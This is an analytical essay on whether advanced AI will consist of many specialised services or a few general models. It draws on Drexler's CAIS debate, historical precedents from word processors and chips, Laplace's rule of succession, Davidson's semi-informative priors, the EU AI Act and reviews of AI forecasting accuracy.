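Barnett expects only a few companies to develop base models, because few can afford the fixed cost. He thought a developer two orders of magnitude behind the leader would have almost no market share. That seems too strong for models that other companies adapt, since a buyer with a narrow task wants a cheap model that is good enough. But the adapted models come from few sources. Wang's scheduler and Thomson Reuters' legal model were both adapted from Alibaba's Qwen models, and the radiology model from Google's Gemma.

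Products adapted from the same model can also share its faults. Suppose two AI systems check each other's work and each misses 1% of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same error 0.01% of the time. If they inherited the same blind spot, that could rise to 1%. Separately trained specialists would have less of this problem, whereas a second copy of a single general system would add little protection. Barnett thought having few developers might make up for the danger, because a few companies are easier to control than thousands.

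Barnett also expected automation to spread suddenly. In his example, a budget of $1.1 trillion is enough to automate one task using separate models, or 101 tasks using a general model. With just under $1 trillion, neither approach automates anything. Barnett saw this jump as one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

This prediction depends heavily on the invented figures, under which the general model is useless until it is finished. Real models became useful in stages, and Barnett accepted that generality grows gradually. He guessed that going from a model that can do a few valuable tasks to one that can do nearly everything people do would take 10⁵ to 10¹⁰ times as much training computation. Adaptation can also be slow for reasons other than price. Wang, for example, needed hundreds of batches of recorded decisions before training could start.

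### Did GPT-4 count for or against Drexler?

Barnett thought that CAIS needed an update but that Drexler had got some important things right, including that the world would have millions of AIs rather than one huge system acting as a unified entity. A commenter on Barnett's post disagreed, arguing that all the copies of GPT-4 were the same model, with the same memories and much the same values, and that an upgrade changed them all at once. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's expectations had held up better, because Drexler had described a world of modular services and the field had instead produced a few big models from a few big laboratories.

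Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was general and not very modular, and that its identical copies counted against Drexler's view. But he pointed out that it answered requests and did not work with its other copies towards long-term goals. He therefore saw it as just the kind of bounded service Drexler had described.

Barnett and the commenter could both cite GPT-4 as support because the commenter counted trained models, which were few, while Barnett counted the many services those models provided. They also confused breadth with autonomy. GPT-4's breadth was evidence against the specialised systems Drexler had expected, but its lack of independent goals supported his view that advanced AI need not be an agent. Later systems act on their own for much longer, which weakens Barnett's defence of Drexler on autonomy but doesn't change the evidence on breadth.

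CAIS was also vague enough to fit many outcomes. Another commenter recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building. If so, the concentration of AI development in a few companies doesn't refute him, but a model that allows for one company or thousands doesn't predict much about the industry. Barnett agreed that people in these debates rarely make predictions clear enough to score.

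As a rough test, the first commenter suggested that a world with millions of different fine-tuned versions of the biggest language models, owned by different companies, would somewhat resemble Drexler's forecast. In 2023 the commenter saw this happening only with smaller open models such as Llama, did not expect it for the biggest ones, and offered to bet on it.

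## Which past designs count as precedents

The four positions differ first on which past cases resemble advanced AI closely enough to be a guide to it. Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo argued about this in 2019, in the comments under Ngo's critique of Drexler. Ngo had started from the human precedent. Shah replied that Drexler's model used a different prior, based on how earlier advances in technology came about. Shah considered that history stronger evidence than the way evolution produced intelligence.

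Ngo agreed that automated research would speed up AI, but he was asking what AI will look like once it can do basically all human cognitive work. He wrote that no past technology had looked like either a single agent or a distributed system with that ability, so he still considered the human case the most relevant. Shah answered that he didn't know what to say beyond "I disagree", and called the exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one set of past cases with another. He added that the human case deserved some weight, and that he wasn't sure how much they disagreed.

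What remained was mostly a disagreement about weights. Suppose a forecaster gives weight *w* to the technology precedent and the rest to the human one. The probability that advanced AI will be a single general system is then

P(general) = *w* P_T + (1 − *w*) P_H

where P_T and P_H are the probabilities that each precedent suggests. Neither man gave figures, but if P_T is 0.2 and P_H is 0.8, a weight of 0.7 on technology gives 38% and a weight of 0.3 gives 62%. Two people could agree about everything in both records and still make opposite forecasts.

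Shah compared AI to past cases based on how people develop it, and Ngo based on what it will be able to do. Ngo was right that no technology has yet done all human work. But earlier technologies can still be useful precedents, just as engineers often learn about a bridge longer than any before it from shorter ones, because the same forces act on both. Humans have the relevant abilities, but they are an imperfect precedent because they came about in a very different way from AI.

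### The reference class problem

Philosophers have a name for this difficulty. The reference class problem arises because any single case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome differs from one class to another. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave the example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), and asked for the probability that he would live to sixty-one. If *A* is his survival, *C*₁ the class of Englishmen aged fifty and *C*₂ the class of people with consumption, then

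P(*A* | *C*₁) ≠ P(*A* | *C*₂)

and Smith belongs to both classes.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide a forecast, though many philosophers think it affects only those that define probability as frequency. He separates the question of what Smith's probability of survival really is from the question of which probability to rely on, for instance when selling him life insurance. He dissolves the first by treating all probabilities as conditional, so Smith can have one probability relative to his age and nationality and another relative to his illness without contradiction. He concedes that the second question remains, and it is the one Shah and Ngo faced. Advanced AI can have one probability of being general relative to past technologies and another relative to known intelligences,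 but a forecaster has to settle on a single number.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith, that might be fifty-year-old Englishmen with consumption. For AI, a forecaster can narrow technologies to software, and software to programs that learn, but there are no past examples of programs that can do all human work.

The choice of precedents also leaves room for wishful thinking. *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a question on a discussion forum, describes a friend called Josh, who is male, likes jazz, was born in Germany and has a freckle on his toe. Each fact puts Josh in a different reference class, and forecasters can nearly always find one that gives the answer they want.

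Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who predicts many individual probabilities at once, though they can't solve it for one individual. An insurer can check its estimates against thousands of customers, but forecasts about advanced AI can't be checked this way because it will arrive only once.

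### The outside view

Forecasters often call a prediction from past cases the "outside view". The term originally meant setting aside the details of a case and using statistics from a class of similar cases, called a reference class. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use the term for many other things, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. Sharing the name gives the other methods credibility that only the original one has earned.

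Kokotajlo recommends replacing the term with the name of the method actually used. He describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since it can have fewer cases and weaker similarities. His sample sentence for an analogy describes being torn between seeing AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species, which is very close to the disagreement between Shah and Ngo.

By this standard both precedents are analogies. The human precedent has one case. The technology precedent could draw on thousands of cases, but Drexler supported it with examples such as race cars and buses and did not count how many technologies had become more general instead of more specialized.

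Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far. One reviewer objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and that this is no reason to give them up. Another agreed that the label had made some weak arguments sound strong, but kept using it for reasoning from patterns rather than mechanisms. That distinction helps with the history of machines, where the pattern is mixed and the mechanisms are fairly clear.

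### Dedicated word processors

ENIAC, an American computer of 1946, could in theory do any calculation, but its operators mostly used it to compute artillery tables and had to rewire it by hand for anything else. Later computers kept their instructions in memory, so operators could change the job by loading another program.

Specialised computers remained in use after that. Word processing moved from general machines to specialised ones and back within about twenty years. Programmers were editing text on shared general-purpose computers in the 1960s. In 1970 a Boston law firm bought a small general-purpose computer for its documents, and the machine could also do accounts.

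Dedicated word processors then took over the market. Vydec, a small American company, launched one in 1973 that showed a full page on its screen, and sold it for $18,000 in 1977. Wang Laboratories followed in 1976 with a range whose largest model let up to 14 workstations share files. According to Bloomberg figures quoted in BizTech (2017), more than 80% of the 2,000 largest US companies used Wang's office equipment in the early 1980s, and the company's sales reached $2.2 billion in 1984.

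Personal computers were a poor substitute at first. The standard Apple II of 1977 showed only 40 characters per line and had no lower-case letters. By late 1981, a comparison of 14 products found that dedicated machines and programs for small computers had similar abilities, although three of the four best products were dedicated machines. But the dedicated machines with full screens cost between $6,000 and $16,000, more than a comparable small computer with a program.

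By the mid-1980s many companies were switching from dedicated word processors to general-purpose computers. Digital Equipment Corporation's dedicated DECmate sold badly, and *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026) describes the DECmate's successor as a machine that could work as either a word processor or a general-purpose computer. Wang filed for bankruptcy in 1992, according to the Computer History Museum's *Wang Laboratories, Inc*. Poor succession planning and late products also hurt the company, so its reliance on specialised machines doesn't fully explain its failure.

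General-purpose personal computers beat dedicated word processors without being better at the job. They took many years to share files as easily as Wang's machines had, but they could win on price and flexibility because tailored hardware had so little to offer. By the mid-1970s, a word processor contained much the same microprocessor, memory, screen and disk drive as a personal computer, and differed mostly in its program. *A Brief History of Word Processing* describes the move from instructions wired into the machine to programs on disks as the most important advance in the field. Once the specialised part was a program, other companies could imitate it on a general machine. MultiMate, a program for personal computers, sold well largely because it worked so much like a Wang.

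Instructions or fine-tuning can turn a general AI model into a specialised product, much as a disk turned a personal computer into a word processor. The word processor survived as a narrow program, so this history fits the idea that general models will be adapted to particular tasks better than the idea that one system will do everything by itself.

The comparison between personal computers and general AI models is weaker on running costs. A personal computer costs no more to run while someone types a letter just because it can also calculate a budget, but a large general model uses a lot of computing power even on a simple request. Cheap narrow machines can also stay popular after a general one arrives. Sales of electronic typewriters kept growing until at least 1988, years after the personal computer had become a standard office machine.

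In the early 1970s, "word processing" meant a plan to replace secretaries, who did a bit of everything, with specialist typists in a central office. One advocate claimed that a well-run centre could speed up the work by 500% to 1,000%. The machines were too expensive to give to every secretary, so managers had a good reason to centralise. But the centres disappointed many companies, especially those whose work was complex and kept changing. When the machines became cheap, typing went back to secretaries, and later managers did their own. Drexler's premise that division of labour is worthwhile was true of typing mainly while the equipment was expensive.

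### The return of specialised chips

Computer chips, by contrast, have recently become more specialized. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) argue that computing is splitting up again as users move from universal processors (CPUs) to chips that do fewer things better.

Sales of CPUs paid for improvements, which brought more sales. By one estimate, CPU performance has risen about 400,000-fold since 1971. A company that designed its own chip for one task risked having ordinary CPUs catch up before it recovered the cost. From about 2004, physical limits made it harder to speed up chips by shrinking their parts. The yearly improvement in CPU performance was 8% between 2008 and 2013, down from a peak of 48%.

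Thompson and Spanuth compare a specialised chip with a series of CPUs that costs the same over *T* years. The specialised chip's performance stays at *P*_s, while the CPUs start at *P*_u and improve at a rate *r*. The specialised chip does more work in total if

*P*_s *T* > ∫₀ᵀ *P*_u *e*^{*rt*} d*t* = *P*_u (*e*^{*rT*} − 1) / *r*

Over five years, the specialised chip has to start out about 3.1 times as fast as a CPU if CPUs improve by 48% a year, but only 1.2 times as fast if they improve by 8% a year.

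The number of chips matters as well, because someone has to pay the fixed cost of designing them and preparing to manufacture them. For the most advanced technology this was about $80 million in 2018, which comes to $80 a chip for a million chips and over $5,000 a chip for 15,000. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a project would need before specialising paid off:

| Initial speed advantage | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
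|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

When CPU improvement slowed, a specialised chip with a modest speed advantage became worth making at about a twelfth of the volume previously needed. Some users still have no good alternative to CPUs. Databases would gain little because their calculations don't suit specialised circuits, and a scientist with an unusual calculation can't order thousands of chips. Thompson and Spanuth expect these users to suffer as others switch to specialised chips, because there will be less money for improving CPUs.

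The pace of improvement matters in the same way for AI. A company that trains a specialised model today has to compete with next year's general models. While those improve quickly, the specialised model has a short useful life. If general models began to improve more slowly, as CPUs did, many more specialised models would be worth making.

However, specialised models have much lower fixed costs than specialised chips. Adapting a small open model can cost a few thousand dollars, so a specialised model can pay for itself on much less work. Its developer can also repeat the fine-tuning on a better general model when one appears. Specialised models are therefore likely to be more common than specialised chips were when CPUs dominated, and to go out of date quickly.

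The return of specialised chips is not in itself evidence that AI models will become narrower. Google was among the first companies to design chips for neural networks, and those chips can run a general model as well as a narrow one. Running cost is one of the main disadvantages of general models, and specialised hardware lowers it.

### Graphics chips

Engineers originally designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, which means doing the same simple calculation for many points at once. Neural networks need a lot of the same kind of arithmetic. In 2007 the chip company NVIDIA released CUDA, software that made GPUs much easier to program for other work. In 2012 researchers used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the boom in deep learning. NVIDIA estimated in 2017 that a GPU ran this kind of network at least 35 times as fast as a CPU.

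That speed is about what one would expect from the design. A typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock speed but does roughly 100 times as many calculations at each step, so it can do about 33 times as many a second. It achieves this only when the calculations can run side by side. As a rough approximation, if a share *p* of a job can run in parallel and the rest runs at a third of the CPU's speed, the GPU is faster by a factor of

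1 / (3(1 − *p*) + *p*/33)

The GPU is 33 times as fast as the CPU when the whole job can run in parallel, but only about 3 times as fast when nine-tenths of it can. When only half of it can, the GPU is slower, at 0.66 times the CPU's speed.

Thompson and Spanuth count GPUs as specialised, though they acknowledge that GPUs have benefited a broad range of applications. By the practical test of narrowness, GPUs are fairly general, because moving them from games to neural networks took new programs but no new kind of chip. They specialise in one type of calculation that many fields turned out to need. Sales volume also helped, because gamers had paid much of the fixed cost before AI researchers needed the chips.

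Language models have a similar history, since training them to continue text made them useful for many of the jobs people can describe in words. Drexler's argument begins with products that each fit a particular function, but a product's intended function can be a poor guide to how widely people will use it. GPUs also still need a CPU to run the operating system and direct their work. A chatbot with a chess engine has the same arrangement.

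### Choosing between precedents

Forecasters could prefer the precedent with more cases, which would favour technology over the single human case, but the number of cases depends on how one counts. Word processing on personal computers could count as one success for a general machine or as dozens for specialised programs. The histories of word processors, CPUs and GPUs also aren't independent, because all depended on the same improvements in chip manufacturing.

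With enough cases, there is a statistical way to decide which differences between them matter. Edward Cheng, a law professor, proposed in 2009 that courts treat the choice of a reference class as a choice between statistical models. One standard method is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of frequencies that the model estimates and *L* is the probability it gives to the observed data. The model with the lowest score is best. The first term penalises needless divisions.

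Suppose that 60 of 100 past technologies became specialised (these figures are invented). Treating them all as one class gives a score of 136.6, where lower is better. Suppose also that 50 of them were expensive to adapt to new uses, and 40 of those became specialised, while the other 50 were cheap to adapt, and 20 of those did. Dividing the technologies by the cost of adapting them lowers the score to 121.3, so the division is worth making. Dividing them by the first letter of the inventor's name might instead give two groups of 50, with 31 specialised technologies in one and 29 in the other. That scores 138.4, which is worse than no division, so the method would exclude this irrelevant feature.

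The method needs enough data, though. With only 10 technologies in the same proportions, putting them all in one class scores 15.5 and dividing them by cost of adaptation scores 15.7, so the method would reject a division that 100 cases strongly support. A forecaster with a handful of well-studied machines and one intelligent species has even fewer cases to work with.

Another test of a precedent is how well it has predicted things before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the work of Theodore Modis, who thinks he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history. An S-curve rises quickly and then levels off, and it describes some animal populations well. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and forecast that use would level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional,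 so the miss doesn't discredit him, but a method's success with animals is weak evidence that it will work for technology.

Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend mainly on subjective views of history, which technical knowledge can't settle. That is too pessimistic about the narrower question of breadth, because there has been a relevant result since Shah and Ngo's exchange, the success of general language models. If *q*_T and *q*_H are the probabilities that the technology and human precedents gave this result beforehand, the weight on technology should change from *w* to

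*w*′ = *w* *q*_T / (*w* *q*_T + (1 − *w*) *q*_H)

With a starting weight of 0.7 and illustrative probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the weight falls to about 0.44. The real change should perhaps be smaller. Shah preferred the technology record but also expected integrated systems to overtake collections of services eventually, so it isn't clear that the record made general models so unlikely.

The most useful test of a precedent is whether the causes behind it also apply to AI. This lets people investigate things like what a specialised version costs and how fast the general alternative is improving, instead of debating whether AI is more like a machine or a species. But anyone can find a convincing cause for an outcome they already know, and three histories are too few to rule out that mistake. Still, the causes that mattered for computers suggest a testable forecast. The personal computer should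 be the better guide to AI while general models keep improving quickly, and the specialised chip should be the better guide if their progress slows.

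## How much a long past pattern tells about the future

Forecasters can also extrapolate from AI's own record rather than from other technologies. Narrow systems dominated in each of the 63 years from 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop was held, through 2018, just before Drexler published his report. A run that long looks like strong evidence about the next decade, and forecasters can use a well-known formula to estimate how strong.

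### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past *n* days. He assumed that every day has the same unknown probability *p* of a sunrise, and that at the start all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After *n* sunrises, high values of *p* are more plausible than low ones, and the chance of another *m* sunrises in a row is

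∫₀¹ *p*^{*n*+*m*} d*p* / ∫₀¹ *p*^{*n*} d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After *n* sunrises in a row, the rule of succession gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the sun will rise the next day, as if people had seen one extra sunrise and one day without a sunrise before they began counting.

If we count years in which narrow AI dominated instead of sunrises, the chance of one more after 63 of them is 64/65, or 98.5%, and the chance of ten more is 64/74, or about 86%. The chance that the run continues unbroken doesn't fall to 50% until 2082, after another 64 years.

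Laplace added that anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule is for people who know nothing about causes, but a good deal is known about why early AI was narrow.

### Years, paradigms and doublings

Counting in months hardly changes the answer, since 757/877 is also about 86%. Counting something other than time can change it more. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt 2022) describes AI's history as a series of research programmes, including logical reasoning after Dartmouth, expert systems in the 1980s, and neural networks, which became far more powerful in the 2010s. If these are three paradigms and all of them produced narrow systems, the chance that the next one will too is 4/5, or 80%. Splitting early neural networks and deep learning into separate paradigms and adding the insect-like robots of the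 1980s and 1990s makes five, which gives 6/7, or about 86%.

The 80% also applies to the next paradigm, whenever it arrives, rather than to the next ten years. By this way of counting, narrow systems are certain to stay dominant over those ten years if no new paradigm appears, and their chance falls to 4/6, or 67%, if two appear.

Doublings of computing power are another possible unit. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) assumes that the most anyone spent on computing for one AI system grew from $1 in 1956 to about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. The price of computing fell by a factor of 10¹¹ over the same period. Together these make about 59 doublings. From 2012 to 2018, spending on the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years. Ten more years of tenfold growth every two years would add about 17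 doublings even if chips got no cheaper, and the chance that narrow dominance lasts through them is 60/77, or 78%.

The same formula applied to the same history also gives different figures for different starting dates. Davidson considers 2000 as an alternative to 1956, because computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable around then. Counting from 2000 to 2018 gives 19 years of narrow systems and a 67% chance (20/30) of ten more.

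### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson wanted to know when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI each year, and that nobody had yet succeeded. Laplace's rule would have given this person a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, so Davidson replaced the rule with a family of rules that have four adjustable inputs:

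1. the probability of success on the first trial;
2. the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast repeated failure lowers that probability;
3. the date when counting starts;
4. the unit that counts as a trial.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*k* and there is one virtual success, then after *n* failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*k* + *n*). Fifty failures would lower a starting chance of 1/100 to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, they would lower it to 1/600, which Davidson thinks is far too large a drop for someone who already expected a long wait.

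He chose the first-trial probability by looking at several kinds of past achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He considered all these comparisons fairly weak and settled on about 1/300 per year, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. That gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting trials by growth in the number of researchers instead of by year raised this to 8%, and counting them by growth in computing power raised it to 15%. His overall estimate in 2021 was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

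These figures don't carry over to the question of breadth. Davidson defines AGI as "computer program(s)" that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, so a complete set of Drexler's services would count. A general-purpose system could also dominate the market long before it matched people at everything. But the method does carry over. If 1/*k* is the chance that narrow dominance ends in its first year, the chance that it lasts *m* more years after *n* is

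(*k* + *n* − 1) / (*k* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case *k* = 2. The table compares a forecast made in 1956, when there was no record, with one made after 63 years of narrow systems.

| Assumed chance that the pattern ends in its first year | Forecast in 1956 that it lasts ten years | Forecast after 63 years that it lasts ten more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 9% | 86% |
| 1 in 20 | 66% | 89% |
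| 1 in 100 | 91% | 94% |
| 1 in 300 | 97% | 97% |

Laplace's rule can underestimate how long something will last, as in Davidson's example of a new building that has stood for a month. The rule gives it roughly even odds of lasting another month, which is far too low because most buildings last much longer. Correcting this error makes continued specialisation look more likely.

But little of the higher confidence in the table comes from the record. Someone who starts at 1 in 300 is 97% confident before seeing any AI, and 63 years of evidence add less than a percentage point. Davidson similarly found that the failure to build AGI so far could not justify a very low estimate, and that people who give one must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. By the same reasoning, people who are nearly certain that AI will stay narrow need a reason other than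 how long it has been narrow.

### Would early AI have been narrow anyway?

The strength of the record as evidence depends on what each view would have led people to expect. Suppose someone in 2018 gives even odds to two views. On one, specialised systems win however much computing power developers have. On the other, general systems win, but only once computing power is large. Early AI would be narrow on both views. The probability of the record is 1 on the specialist view and perhaps 0.9 on the other, which leaves a small chance that a clever design would have produced a general system early. The probability of the specialist view after 63 narrow years is then

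(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

so six decades have moved it by about three percentage points.

The result is very different if general systems should have won at any scale. The dominance of narrow systems would then have had a probability of perhaps 0.1, and the same calculation gives the specialist view a probability of 0.5/0.55, or about 91%.

A forecaster who doesn't know which version of the general view is right can divide the 50% between them:

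| View | Probability before | Probability of the record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists win at any scale | 50% | 1 | 67% |
| General systems win once computing power is large | 25% | 0.9 | 30% |
| General systems win at any scale | 25% | 0.1 | 3% |

The past pattern makes the specialist view more probable, but nearly all of that added probability comes from the version of the general view in which scale doesn't matter. The General Problem Solver's failure was good evidence against that version, but hardly any evidence about what a network trained on much of the internet could do.

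Laplace's rule doesn't account for this because it treats every year that AI stays task-specific as new information. If general systems need a certain amount of computing power, another year below that amount tells us almost nothing about what will happen above it. Davidson's model can allow for this through its starting date. In one version, he assumes that nobody could develop AGI with less computation than a human brain does in two weeks, roughly 10²¹ operations. This excludes nearly all the failures since 1956. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold had been passed by then.

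One fair objection is that this reply is too convenient, because anyone whose theory has failed for 60 years can say that it applies only above a threshold nobody has reached. A threshold invented to rescue a theory should get a low prior probability. But people had linked general intelligence to computing power well before language models succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation behind evolution in 2012, and Sutton published his essay on computing power in 2019.

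Later evidence can also test the threshold view. The record up to 2018 multiplies the odds in favour of specialists by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A single result from a large system would more than cancel that effect if the result was twice as likely on the threshold view as on the specialist view.

### Which causes of narrowness have changed

A past pattern supports a forecast only while its causes last. Most of the causes that kept AI narrow have weakened.

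With pretraining, developers no longer have to write knowledge into a program by hand or label examples for each task. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2018 lecture that it works much better to start with a system that has "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" (quoted in a book excerpt in Fortune, 2026). He added that such a system ends up with a lot of linguistic knowledge that people didn't put there.

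Shadbolt writes that the data for recognising images, understanding language or diagnosing disease was also limited and expensive for the first half of AI's history. Then the web supplied billions of pages and pictures. Computing power grew as well. Deep Blue ran at 11 billion operations per second in 1997, and by Shadbolt's figures the chips behind AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol were about a million times faster.

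Poor transfer between tasks has been less fully overcome. After IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the quiz game *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the company tried to move it into medicine, but produced assistants for routine tasks rather than a system that could do a physician's work. In 2021 AI100 still listed generalising between tasks, and learning new ones without forgetting the old, as abilities researchers were working towards. Language models now routinely transfer what they learn across many kinds of work with text, but the experiments on joint training show that transfer can still be weak or negative.

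Running costs still favour small systems for simple, frequent jobs. Physical skills are also harder to learn from the web than law or programming, because people write down much less of what their hands do. The past pattern of task-specific design is therefore a better guide to simple, frequent jobs and to robots than to office work.

### Extrapolating from language models

People who expect general models to stay ahead because they are ahead now are making the same kind of inference from a much shorter record. If general models have led since 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, they have led for four years, and Laplace's rule gives them a 5/15, or 33%, chance of leading for ten more. That is a poor argument against general models, just as 86% was a poor argument for narrow ones, because the rule doesn't account for whether the causes of a lead will last.

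One cause was fast growth in spending, which cannot continue forever. A training budget that started at $4.6 million in 2020 and grew tenfold every two years would pass $100 billion in 2029 and $10 trillion in 2033, nearly a tenth of the world's annual output. The supply of good text is also finite. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the latest AI100 study finds that scaling is hitting limits.

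Recent results show little sign of a slowdown. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four sources of progress, all still working in October 2026: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation when a model answers, and the software that lets models act as agents. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Progress could slow without making AI narrower, since a general model that stops improving is still general. But specialised models would then stay useful for longer, as specialised chips did once ordinary processors improved more slowly.

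Extrapolating a trend is different from assuming that things will stay as they are, and it has sometimes worked well. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) recalls that people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. By July 2026 he believed this was happening, partly because founders had told him about large profits on prediction markets. Such reports are weak evidence, since losing systems get less publicity. But that month the Forecasting Research Institute also announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test.

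### What people concluded in 2021 and 2022

Several authors described AI as narrow shortly before general chatbots became popular. Their descriptions were mostly reasonable, so it is more useful to examine the conclusions they drew from them.

AI100's 2021 panel did not infer much from the past pattern, since it also saw transformers as a promising route to generality. It was more pessimistic about common sense, and suggested AI might never acquire it without closer contact with the physical world. The study returns to the same questions every five years, so its judgements are unusually easy to check. In November 2026, Stanford HAI (2026), which runs the study, summarised the new report as describing a technology that had "outrun both expectations and governance".

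In spring 2022, Shadbolt went further, calling AI systems "singular task-achieving architectures". He thought AGI unlikely "any time soon" and expected a continuing "speciation" in which AI fills more and more niches. Yet the same essay describes GPT-3 as adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so he had noticed the change but still based his forecast on the old pattern.

That forecast is hard to call simply right or wrong. Shadbolt set a demanding standard for general intelligence. He thought the greatest obstacle to AGI was that AI systems have so little contact with the world around them, and he also discussed self-awareness at length. A chatbot that can draft a contract and debug a program does not meet that standard. AI has also filled many more niches, as he expected, though often with adapted general models. But the description of AI systems as built for single tasks is now out of date.

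DW's *Will artificial intelligence ever rival human thinking?* appeared on 19 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT. It states that AI systems "can really only do one task" and gives the example of Pluribus, a program that beat top poker players but couldn't play blackjack. It also reports that this narrowness is changing. Eng Lim Goh, then chief technology officer of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, told DW that language models had gone from correcting spelling to holding conversations, but were still very narrow compared with somebody's job. Goh's comparison was good because a system can be much broader than a poker program and still cover only part of a job.

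A true description of the present is not a failed forecast, even if it becomes false soon afterwards. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) makes this distinction about his own work. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he still thinks that was probably true at the time. But he had also suspected that language models were poorly suited to forecasting because they seemed bad at producing new insights. He dropped that explanation once they began solving important open problems in mathematics.

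Laplace's rule gave narrow AI's dominance an 86% chance of lasting, and so a 14% chance of ending. Even if it has ended, that one outcome can't show that the forecast was wrong. The better criticism is that a forecaster who used the rule ignored available information about why AI had been narrow.

### Intended purposes in the EU AI Act

Legislators had to act on the same pattern. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, classified AI systems largely by intended purpose, the use the provider meant them for. It set strict requirements for systems meant for tasks such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. This suited a program built to rank CVs, but it was a poor fit for a model that could also write poetry and explain tax law, and whose developer might have no particular purpose in mind.

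The member states began to deal with the problem before ChatGPT existed. Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, added an article on general-purpose systems to a compromise text in November 2021. In December 2022 the member states agreed on a position that included requirements for such systems, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for foundation models. The final Act, adopted in 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever its intended use.

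The Commission described the AI products of 2021 fairly well, but it mistakenly built a law meant to last for many years around a feature of those products that was already changing. Even so, the final Act still uses intended purpose to decide which systems are high-risk, because an employer who buys a CV-ranking tool has a definite purpose for it even if the model inside it can be used for many things.

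### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts is a broader test of how people extrapolate in AI. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

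| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
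| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

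Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. So a forecaster who made every prediction more dramatic would have done worse on those questions.

The scores concern how fast AI improved, and none of these forecasters were predicting whether systems would be narrow or general. The missed forecasts are also not fully independent, since a single acceleration in AI progress could have caused all of them. They are better evidence about how people forecast than about how general AI systems will be.

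Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or the older one would return, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also misread low test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, rising from 2% to 4% is as big a step as rising from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

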